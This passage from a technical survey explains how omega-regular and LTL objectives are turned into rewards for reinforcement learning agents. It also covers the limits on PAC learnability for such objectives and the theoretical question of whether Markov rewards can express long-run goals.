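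Parity automata are similarly difficult to translate into rewards. When transitions are probabilistic, the rewards (−n)ᵖ need a larger base that depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Even with such a base, the average reward does not equal the probability of satisfying the parity condition.

### Guesses that do no harm

Hahn and colleagues avoided Rabin pairs by using limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton has two parts. The first has no accepting transitions, and the automaton chooses nondeterministically when and where to enter the second. The second part is deterministic and has no transitions back to the first. The two-state automaton for "eventually only b" has this form, since it moves to its second state once, on the guess that no more a's will come.

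These automata recognise every omega-regular property. In the product, each possible guess gives the agent an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's.

An opponent could exploit such a guess, but the random transitions of an MDP do not depend on it. Under a positional policy in a finite MDP, the run eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. This set determines which labels recur, even though the next label may still be random, so the agent can postpone its guess until the run has entered it. A learning agent has to discover when to guess by trial and error. If it guesses too early, it ends up in a part of the product without rewards, and it can guess differently in the next episode.

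The same idea turns a parity automaton into a Büchi automaton. The construction adds one copy of the automaton for each even priority k. At any moment the agent may jump from the original into a copy, guessing that k will keep recurring and that no higher priority will appear again. In that copy, every occurrence of k is accepting, and any higher priority leads to a dead end. Priorities from 0 to 4 require three copies in addition to the original, so the new automaton has about four times as many states.

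Some nondeterministic automata are unsafe to use this way. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automaton that accepts every word over a and b but must predict each letter before reading it. If fair coin tosses produce the letters, it predicts the first ten correctly with probability 1/1,024 and all of them with probability 0, although every word satisfies the property. They call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance when the agent must make the guesses as it goes equals the highest probability of satisfying the property. Deterministic and history-deterministic automata meet this condition, as do the limit-deterministic automata that the usual constructions produce.

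Some automata that pass are easier to learn with than others. An agent that starts with random choices rarely gets a long sequence of guesses right. With four options at each of five guesses, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, compared with once in 32 if there are two options. The 2019 paper therefore introduced "slim" automata, which never offer more than two options. It also recommended automata that allow a guess only after some evidence. For "eventually always p", the automaton might allow the guess only after p has held twice in a row, which stops the agent from guessing too early, while p is still switching on and off. Learning is also easier when the automaton lets the agent take back a wrong guess.

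### A small chance of reaching the goal

Once the objective is a Büchi condition, the 2018 method converts it into the task of reaching a goal:

1. Add a goal state to the product, where the run ends.
2. At every accepting transition, send the agent to the goal with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. Otherwise the run continues as before.
3. Pay a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else.

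A run with n accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability 1 − ζⁿ. A run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. A run with only three accepting transitions should get no credit, but at ζ = 0.99 it reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03.

This false credit can be much larger. Policy X makes 100 accepting visits on average before it breaks down, and it reaches the goal with probability

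(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ),

which is about 0.503 at ζ = 0.99. Y and the steady policy reach the goal with probability 1, so they still rank above X. The gambling policy reaches it with probability 0.5. If X and the gambling policy were the only options, ζ = 0.99 would therefore favour X, which never satisfies the objective. At ζ = 0.999, X's probability falls to 0.09 and the ranking is correct.

Hahn and colleagues proved that a policy's false credit is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final set of states. A finite MDP has finitely many positional policies, so when ζ is close enough to 1, the false credit is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because a policy that can get stuck in a region without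 accepting transitions has some chance of missing the goal. Otherwise, how close ζ must be to 1 depends on the MDP, which is unknown, so no single value works for every MDP.

The scheme is faithful, but the reward arrives late. At ζ = 0.99, Y needs about 100 accepting visits, or 20,000 steps, to reach the goal. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) identifies these long episodes as the method's main drawback.

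Discounting too strongly also causes problems. If the agent uses γ = 0.99 on top of ζ = 0.99, X is worth 0.34 and Y only 0.012, which reverses their order again. But Q-learning still needs some discounting. Suppose the agent's initial estimate is 1 everywhere, and it reaches a dead end that only leads back to itself. Without discounting, each update replaces the dead end's value with the same value, so it stays at 1, whereas with any γ below 1, repeated updates shrink it toward 0.

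### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues raised this objection in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and built the discounting into the reward scheme. In an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. In any other state, it receives nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ. In effect, the agent receives the expected value of the chance to reach the goal without waiting to reach it.

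If n ordinary steps separate each accepting visit from the next, the run is worth

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ)

from an accepting state. For this to approach 1 for every n, γ must approach 1 much faster than γ_B does. More precisely, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must tend to 0, as it does if γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). Bozkurt and colleagues proved that under this condition, the value of every positional policy tends to its probability of satisfying the objective. Once γ passes some threshold below 1, every optimal policy for these rewards is therefore also optimal for the specification.

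Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. For the four policies above, the schemes compare as follows:

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the objective | 1 per visit, γ = 0.99 | 1 per visit, γ = 0.99999 | Probability of reaching the goal, ζ = 0.99 | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 1 | 1.15 | 500 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gambling | 0.5 | 50 | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
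| Steady | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 |

Y and the steady policy rank first in both of the last two columns. With two discount factors, Y still needs γ above about 0.99995 to beat X, the same threshold as with a reward per visit. The benefit of two discount factors is that a run's return never exceeds 1, however often it visits accepting states, so frequent visits cannot compensate for a large chance of failure.

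In their 2020 paper, Hahn and colleagues showed that the two-discount scheme is closely related to their own. The discount γ_B corresponds to ζ multiplied by γ, where ζ makes the rewards faithful and γ makes Q-learning converge. They also proposed two ways to make rewards arrive sooner:

- Pay 1 at every accepting transition, but still end the run there with probability 1 − ζ. The expected total is the probability of reaching the goal divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies does not change. The run with three accepting transitions earns 2.97 on average out of a possible 100.
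- Never end the run, and multiply later rewards by ζ after each accepting transition. The expected total is the same, but it varies less from run to run.

The first works with any standard learning program, but the random endings make the returns noisy. The second needs a program that lets the discount depend on the transition.

The schemes so far assume that the environment's behaviour is purely random. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, a 2020 paper, extended state-dependent discounts to games with an opponent. Because the opponent could exploit the nondeterministic choices of a limit-deterministic automaton, the paper returned to deterministic Rabin automata. The learner's state includes the index of a Rabin pair, so the number of states grows only linearly with the number of pairs.

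### Constant discounts in practice

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) combined limit-deterministic automata with Q-learning several months before Hahn and colleagues did. Its automata can have several accepting sets, all of which the run must visit infinitely often. The agent earns a reward when it reaches a set it has not yet visited in the current round, and a new round begins once it has visited them all. This prevents the agent from collecting rewards at one set forever while neglecting the others.

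They used a constant discount, with γ = 0.9 in the experiments, and stated that the optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This does not hold in general. At γ = 0.9, X earns about 9 and Y about 1. In 2020, Hahn and colleagues called a constant discount "not technically correct" but said it usually works well in practice. A constant discount is reasonable when accepting visits are frequent and no policy with a high discounted reward risks permanent failure.

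The 2018 algorithm also keeps the list of sets still to visit separate from the state the agent uses to choose actions. In the earlier example of a central state with two neighbours, the agent may therefore see the same state each time it returns to the centre, whichever neighbour it should visit next. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) extended the automaton to record past visits and proved that their method can learn an optimal policy if γ is close enough to 1.

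One of the 2018 tests was a simplified version of Pacman, where the agent had to collect two pieces of food without meeting a ghost, and each ghost chased it with probability 0.9. After about 20,000 episodes, the agent had a stable winning policy that took around 25 steps. Q-learning with a reward only for winning did not find one. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) extended the approach to continuous states with neural networks, although its guarantees cover only finite MDPs. It also applied the approach to the game Montezuma's Revenge, on which an influential earlier deep-learning system had scored no points.

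### The early benchmarks

Most models in these experiments were small enough for a conventional program to compute the right answer for comparison. The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues used 21 models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities that the agent had learned.

In one of these models, called *deferred*, the agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. The first chain has about 20 accepting transitions but ends in a region with none, while the second has none along the way but ends in a region that satisfies the objective. In theory every ζ should work, because the second chain succeeds with probability 1. But at ζ = 0.5 the first chain reaches the goal with probability 0.999999, and Q-learning could not tell the two apart. The learned policy chose between them at random until ζ was high enough, and the estimated value of the first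 chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on robots that moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. In one grid, the robot learned to avoid a short route to safety that carried a 20% risk of entering a forbidden cell. Another robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. If it woke the baby, it had to notify an adult first. The automaton for this specification had 47 states, and the resulting product had 940.

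In 2019, Hahn and colleagues tested how the choice of automaton affected learning when a neural network was trained to balance a pole on a cart. They compared a limit-deterministic automaton, a slim one and a hand-made one that let the agent correct its guesses. The learning curves differed, but each averaged only three training runs.

The software tool *Mungojerrie* (2021) lets users compare several of the competing reward schemes on the same models. According to its documentation, one of the schemes may produce suboptimal strategies. Limit-deterministic automata remain in use, including in the 2026 thesis. The standard experimental set-up, however, has been criticised. Most of the early tests returned the agent to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, but a patrol robot or power controller in continuous operation cannot rely on such resets. The newer benchmarks of Kazemi and colleagues,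 published in March 2026, include tasks without resets, and on these the group's translation to average reward was more effective than the discounted methods.

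## What an agent can learn about the infinite future from finite experience, 2018 to 2026

No matter how long an inspector watches the workshop robot, they cannot confirm or rule out that it visits B infinitely often, because it could stop visiting B or return to it at any later step. In 2006 Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given finite run if some finite continuation would settle whether it holds, whatever happened afterwards. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart built monitors with three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The verdict on "never enter B" changes from inconclusive to false if the robot enters B, but the verdict on "visit B infinitely often" is always inconclusive. The same is true of "every request leads to a grant", unless the designer adds a deadline.

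A learning agent can conclude more than a monitor because it can learn how the environment works from its observations. Once it knows that the door between A and B opens with some fixed positive probability on each attempt, it can conclude that a robot that keeps trying will reach B infinitely often with probability 1. How much the agent can conclude depends on what it knows about the environment at the start.

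### Learning rewards under a parity objective

In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound, π_min, on their probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. The agent discovers the rewards during a single run without resets.

Whether a finite-memory strategy satisfies the parity objective with probability 1 depends on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. An agent that knows the possible transitions can therefore compute such a strategy before its first step. It has to learn only how to achieve a high mean payoff while still satisfying the parity objective.

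Suppose that the whole MDP is one end component, so the agent can always return to any state, and that its dominant priority is even. A finite-memory strategy then works as follows:

1. Take random actions for long enough to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards.
2. Compute the policy with the best mean payoff in the estimated model.
3. Repeat forever: follow this policy for a long, fixed number of steps, then take random actions for as many steps as there are states.

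Each random stretch has some fixed chance of visiting the dominant priority, so that priority recurs with probability 1. If the stretches between them are long enough, the random actions lower the mean payoff only slightly. For any ε and δ above 0 that the designer chooses, the mean payoff is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

The initial exploration can take an enormous number of steps. With ten states, π_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires estimates of the transition probabilities that are accurate to about 0.000005. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability that precisely with 99% confidence takes about 100 billion trials. Random actions may also take a very long time to reach distant states, and the bound on exploration is exponential in the number of states.

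If the parity objective must hold on every run, the agent needs infinite memory. In one example from the paper, action a satisfies the objective on every run, while action b may earn more but reaches the required state with only an unknown probability x each time. An agent that always chose b would violate the objective on any run that never reached that state. The agent therefore uses b in longer and longer episodes, and switches permanently to a if an episode ends without reaching the state. If the agent knows only that x is at least 0.05, it can use b 149 times in the first episode, 150 in the second, and so on. The probability that it ever switches is then below 1%.

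Sometimes the agent cannot use the whole end component forever. For example, two workshops may be joined by a corridor with a dominant odd priority. To satisfy the parity objective, the agent can cross the corridor only finitely often, so it must eventually settle in one workshop. The table compares the best mean payoff that Křetínský and colleagues showed an agent can guarantee in each case with the best value compatible with the parity objective.

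| Parity objective holds | Memory | Agent can use the whole component forever | Agent must settle in one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| with probability 1 | finite | near-optimal, with high probability | near-optimal, with high probability |
| with probability 1 | infinite | optimal, with probability 1 | near-optimal, with high probability |
| on every run | infinite | optimal, with high probability | near-optimal, with high probability |

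Křetínský and colleagues gave examples where nothing stronger is possible. An agent with finite memory can store only a limited amount of evidence, and there is always some chance that this evidence is misleading. With infinite memory, the agent can keep exploring forever, less and less often, and correct its mistakes. But if the parity objective must hold on every run, there is always some chance that bad luck forces the agent to give up the action with the higher payoff. In the example of the two workshops, infinite memory does not help, because the agent must stop comparing the workshops after finitely many crossings.

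The results extend to MDPs with several end components, but the guarantee then applies to whichever component the run ends up in. The paper left open how the agent should choose among components it has not yet explored.

### A transition too rare to observe

Without prior knowledge of this kind, the usual goal is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. After a bounded number of samples, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound may depend on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward.

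In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that no such algorithm exists for most LTL formulas. Their argument uses a pair of MDPs that are almost impossible to tell apart. For example, a room might have two buttons. Each press of the first moves the agent to h with probability p, and each press of the second moves it to q with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent can never leave h or q, and its objective is to reach h eventually. It succeeds with probability 1 if it always presses the first button and with probability 0 if it always presses the second.

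The agent does not know which button is which. If p is 10⁻⁸, the probability that it sees either transition in a million presses is at most

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.01.

In the other 99% of cases, the agent's observations are the same whichever button is right. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two versions of the room add up to 1, even if it randomises or uses memory. A policy that is nearly optimal in one version therefore almost always fails in the other.

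From this, Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of samples N:

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 161 million when p = 10⁻⁸ and about 1.6 trillion when p = 10⁻¹². The room has three states and two buttons whatever the value of p, so no bound based on the size of the MDP is large enough for every p. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without having to travel there.

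The same construction works for every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. For "visit B infinitely often", let the room and h both count as B, and let B be unreachable from q. One rare transition then determines whether the run satisfies the formula, however many times the agent has visited B.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives as a class. In their example, the agent chooses between two places that both look safe, but one has a tiny probability of leading to an unsafe state at each step. Yang and colleagues proved the stronger result that every formula that cannot be decided in finite time is unlearnable, not just some safety formula.

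Long-run objectives are hard to learn because a very small change in a transition probability can change their value from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently, and nothing afterwards. If it never breaks down, its mean payoff is 1. If it breaks down with probability 10⁻⁸ per step, its mean payoff is 0 with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected reward falls only from 100 to about 99.9999. A slightly inaccurate model can therefore still lead an agent to good choices under discounting, but to disastrous ones under mean payoff or parity.

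Yang and colleagues also tested several reward translations, including those from the groups of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt. In the two-button room, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and counted how many samples each algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times in ten. The number rose steeply as p fell. The theoretical minimum rises from 16 samples to 1,609 over the same range.

### The formulas that remain learnable

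PAC learning remains possible for finitary formulas, whose truth depends only on the first H steps for some fixed H. Examples are "the alarm is off for the first two steps" and "visit B within 100 steps". The agent can record its progress in the state and maximise a reward over H steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms already existed.

Many practical requirements can be written as finitary objectives. A robot's owner may only need it to avoid falling off a ledge for 10,000 steps, after which a technician inspects it. If the robot has the same small chance of falling at every step, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a chance of about one in a million per step. Three million steps without a fall would establish that with 95% confidence, but no number of steps would establish that the robot never falls. To use a finitary objective, the designer must choose a time scale, such as the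 10,000 steps here.

### Adding knowledge about the environment

An agent learning an infinite-horizon objective can still have a PAC guarantee if the designer supplies some extra information. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2014 that a lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough. With that bound, the agent in the two-button room could work out how long to keep pressing before drawing a conclusion.

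Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a time instead. The ε-recurrence time T of a positional policy is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has entered the set of states where it will stay forever and visited each of them twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all positional policies. Their algorithm takes T as an input and proceeds as follows:

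1. Treat every action that the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it led to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy in this optimistic model.
3. Follow it for T steps from the start, and update the model.
4. Stop when every action available in the states that the policy can reach within T steps is familiar. Until then, return to step 2.

The optimism makes the agent explore, since untried actions look attractive. The number of samples grows polynomially with T, 1/ε and the size of the MDP, and the agent does not need to know which transitions are possible.

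Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million trials before an action counts as familiar, and guarantees a probability of success within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. On a second example, a chain of eight states, far fewer trials were usually enough.

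The recurrence time T is useful only if the designer has a good estimate of it. Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds T using the smallest transition probability. On this grid, that probability is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, although the true T is 19. In the two-button room with p = 10⁻⁸, the true T is about 300 million for ε = 0.05, so the rare transition makes learning slow even when T is known.

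A single slow policy can also make T large, even if the agent has no reason to use it. In 2024 Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee proposed the expected conditional distance for reachability objectives, which is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to games, where the controller must have an optimal and reasonably fast reply to every strategy of the opponent.

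If L is an upper bound on this distance, the agent can ignore everything after

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps. Successful runs take L steps on average, so at most a share L/H of them, which is less than ε/2, can take longer than H. The task then has a finite horizon, and an existing PAC algorithm can solve it with the remaining tolerance of ε/2. For L = 99 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 2,000 steps.

In 2019, Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger published a method that returns a policy when its time runs out, along with an error bound that indicates how much it has learned. In the worst case the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

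### Discounting the formula

Another reply is to change the objective so that the distant future matters less. In 2017 Michael Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, which gives each temporal operator a random deadline. If the deadline expires with probability 0.1 at each step, "eventually h" means reaching h before a deadline that averages about ten steps. In the two-button room with p = 10⁻⁸, the correct button then succeeds with probability about 10⁻⁷ and the wrong one with probability 0. Both are within any reasonable ε of the best, so the agent no longer has to find out which button is correct.

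The change can also reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy reaches h with probability 0.01 at each step, and so reaches it eventually with probability 1. Another reaches h immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise never reaches it. The first policy is better under ordinary LTL, but with the random deadline it scores about 0.09 and the second scores 0.5. Perez and colleagues note that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the original. These versions suit tasks where a late success is worth less.

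The follow-up paper *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a broad class of learnable objectives. Roughly, an objective belongs to this class if a program can calculate, for any permitted error, how many steps determine the objective's value to within that error. Discounted reward qualifies because its later terms shrink at a known rate. Parity and mean payoff do not, because their values don't depend on any finite number of initial steps.

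Reward translations such as the ζ reduction have a related limitation. For a fixed ζ or γ, an agent may be able to learn the translated objective with a PAC guarantee, but it cannot determine whether the chosen ζ or γ is close enough to 1 for the original formula.

### Convergence without a sample bound

An agent can also learn the original objective without extra knowledge if it only has to succeed in the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) do this by guessing the information that a PAC algorithm needs. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. It then takes enough samples that, if the assumption is true, it finds a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

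The guess is wrong in the early stages but eventually becomes correct, at stage 27 if the smallest probability is 10⁻⁸. The tolerance also shrinks, and once it is smaller than the gap between the best positional policy and the next best, any near-optimal policy is exactly optimal. If the gap is 0.01, this holds from stage 7. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Every policy the algorithm returns after some finite stage is therefore optimal.

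The agent cannot detect when it has reached that stage, because the smallest probability and the gap are unknown. Even so, this guarantee is stronger than some others that set no time limit. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a "regret-free" algorithm, whose average loss tends to zero, may still return bad policies infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough.

Reachability is a natural starting point because maximising the probability of a parity objective in an MDP comes down to reaching a suitable end component. Which end components are suitable depends only on which transitions are possible, so an agent that learns a parity objective this way also has to discover the possible transitions. (A separate line of work obtains convergence for all of LTL through average reward.)

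This method stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that can be 4 million numbers. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm that stores only one value and one counter for each state-action pair, or 8,000 numbers. Quasar is Q-learning without a discount factor or intermediate rewards. Target states have a fixed value of 1, other final states have a fixed value of 0, and each update moves the value of an action towards the value of the state it led to.

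The convergence proof requires that there are no end components outside the final states, so every episode ends with probability 1 whatever the agent does. Let w(s) be the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode from s under any policy, and let W be the largest of these numbers. Since one step brings the end one step closer on average, the expected value of w at the next state is at most w(s) − 1. If the error in every state is at most c·w(s), an exact update reduces it to at most

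c(w(s) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/W) · c·w(s).

The factor 1 − 1/W plays the same role as γ in ordinary Q-learning, and the agent does not need to know its value. The factor is 0.99 when W = 100. In the two-button room with p = 10⁻⁸, it is 1 − 10⁻⁸, so the values still converge, but extremely slowly.

A simple example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or make one attempt that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails permanently. If the first attempt succeeds, the estimated value of attempting becomes 1. The next time the agent stays, the estimated value of staying also rises, and with a first step size of 1 it becomes 1. Later failures bring the value of attempting down to 1/2, but staying keeps its value of 1 because it leads back to a state where staying is still the best action. The agent therefore ends up staying forever and never reaches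 the target.

Chang and Bansal tested a version that stores each episode and applies the updates backwards from its end, so that a success affects the whole path at once. It reached the optimal value on every problem they took from a standard benchmark set, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier method. They note that any MDP can be put into the required form by merging each end component into a single state. But an agent in an unknown environment would first have to find the end components. The workshop robot violates the assumption because it can stay in A forever.

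### Which guarantee a deployed agent needs

Alur and colleagues define the two kinds of guarantee in terms of the sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces. Convergence in the limit means the values of these policies approach the best value with probability 1. A PAC guarantee bounds how many of the policies can fall short of near-optimal, and the bound must be computable before learning starts.

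If a company trains a robot for a fixed time and then ships it, the owner needs to know how good the policy is when training stops. A proof that the algorithm converges in the limit doesn't establish this. After a million presses in the two-button room, a convergent algorithm may still be guessing, and no one could tell from its data. The company needs a bound on how many samples are enough to learn a good policy. For a parity or mean-payoff objective, such a bound requires an assumption about the environment, which might come from a manufacturer's failure rates or from the physics of the machine. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the company gets no warning.

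Convergence is more useful for an agent that keeps learning after deployment and can recover from its mistakes. It is also a reasonable minimum requirement for any algorithm, because one that does not converge may choose badly even with unlimited data.

A sample bound doesn't make the learning itself safe. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues returns to the start after every T steps, so it can fall into the trap on the grid many times while it learns. A robot that can't be reset can't learn this way. The agent of Křetínský and colleagues learns within a single run and still satisfies its parity objective, but only because it is given the set of possible transitions at the start.

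## Whether reward can express long-run goals, 2021 to 2024

Translating parity objectives into rewards takes some care, which raises the question of whether reward can express every goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Taha discusses this reward hypothesis in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

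The sum of rewards over an infinite run may diverge, so one has to discount or average the rewards. If averaging is allowed, the reward hypothesis covers mean-payoff objectives by definition, because they are defined by the long-run average of rewards. Parity objectives are not defined by a sum of any kind.

It is also unclear what a reward must do to express a goal. One option is that it only has to make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that such a reward is trivial to construct for any deterministic positional policy. For example, a reward of 1 when the agent picks the same action as the policy, and 0 otherwise, makes the policy optimal. But the designer has to know the right policy beforehand to write this reward, so there is nothing left to learn.

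Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. They do so because the agent rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank the other policies correctly.

The workshop robot's Büchi objective already fails this stricter test if the reward is Markov, which means it depends only on the latest transition. Suppose the robot leaves A with probability p at each step. For every p above 0 it visits B infinitely often with probability 1, so all these policies should tie, and p = 0 should rank below them. With a fixed discount factor, the expected reward changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for every p above 0, it is also the same at p = 0. Average reward has the same problem in this example, because the robot spends a share 1/(1 + p) of its steps in A and the rest in B, and these shares also change continuously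 with p.

### A task with two states and two actions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They consider three definitions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies
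- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length.

For each definition they found a task that no Markov reward captures. In one example there are two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Suppose both actions always move the agent to the other state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted reward that the agent collects in the first state if it always chooses action 1 or action 2 there, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same totals for the second state. A policy's value is one x plus one y. For the two acceptable policies to beat the other two, the reward must satisfy

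x₁ + y₂ > x₁ + y₁, so y₂ > y₁

x₂ + y₁ > x₂ + y₂, so y₁ > y₂,

which is impossible. Average reward fails for the same reason, because it also adds one term per state. For a parity automaton the task is easy: it remembers the last action and moves to a rejecting state for good if the agent repeats it. Abel and colleagues also give a more familiar example, a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one.

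The result depends partly on whether the acceptable policies must tie exactly. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that chooses action 2 in both states. Giving action 1 a higher reward ranks all three acceptable policies above the bad one. But any reward that makes all three exactly optimal makes the bad one optimal too. Parity objectives require exact ties, since every policy that satisfies the objective with probability 1 gets the same score.

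Abel and colleagues gave a polynomial-time test for whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, list the unacceptable policies that differ from it in exactly one action.
2. For every policy on either list, compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state. This does not depend on the reward, so the policy's value is a linear function of the unknown rewards.
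3. Use a linear program to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and the listed alternatives a value lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
4. If the best ε is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward captures the task.

Howard's policy iteration suggests why single changes are enough. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some state improves it. The test works only if rewards can be any real numbers. If they must come from a short list of values, the problem is NP-hard.

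They also ran the test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived examples. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. The first four axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

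- **Completeness.** Any two distributions are comparable, though the preference may be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

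Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, and one distribution is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This is enough to define a reward of some kind. When an agent with history h takes step t, its reward is the change in utility from adding t to h. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute it.

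The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. Write t·A for the step t followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires every step t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

for all A and B. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. The two-state task violates this. After action 1 in the first state, action 2 is better in the second, and after action 2 it is the other way round.

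Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

or value now = reward + γ × value later. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist, and they formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The discount may differ from one transition to another. If it is always 1, the agent maximises total or average reward, and if it is a constant below 1, this is ordinary discounting.

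### Parity and the fifth axiom

Parity seems to pass at first. Let u be 1 for an infinite run that satisfies the objective and 0 for one that does not. Parity is prefix-independent, so adding a step t at the front does not change u, and the equation holds with r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1. These are the only possible values, because a failing run gives 0 = r(t) and a satisfying run then gives 1 = γ(t). Mean payoff gives the same values.

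But then every reward is 0, and so is every sum of rewards, whatever the agent does. Applying the equation n times splits u into the rewards from the first n steps and the utility of the remaining run multiplied by all the discounts so far. With a constant discount below 1 and bounded utility, the second part shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the rewards determine u. For parity and mean payoff, the second part is always the whole of u, so the equation holds but doesn't help specify the goal.

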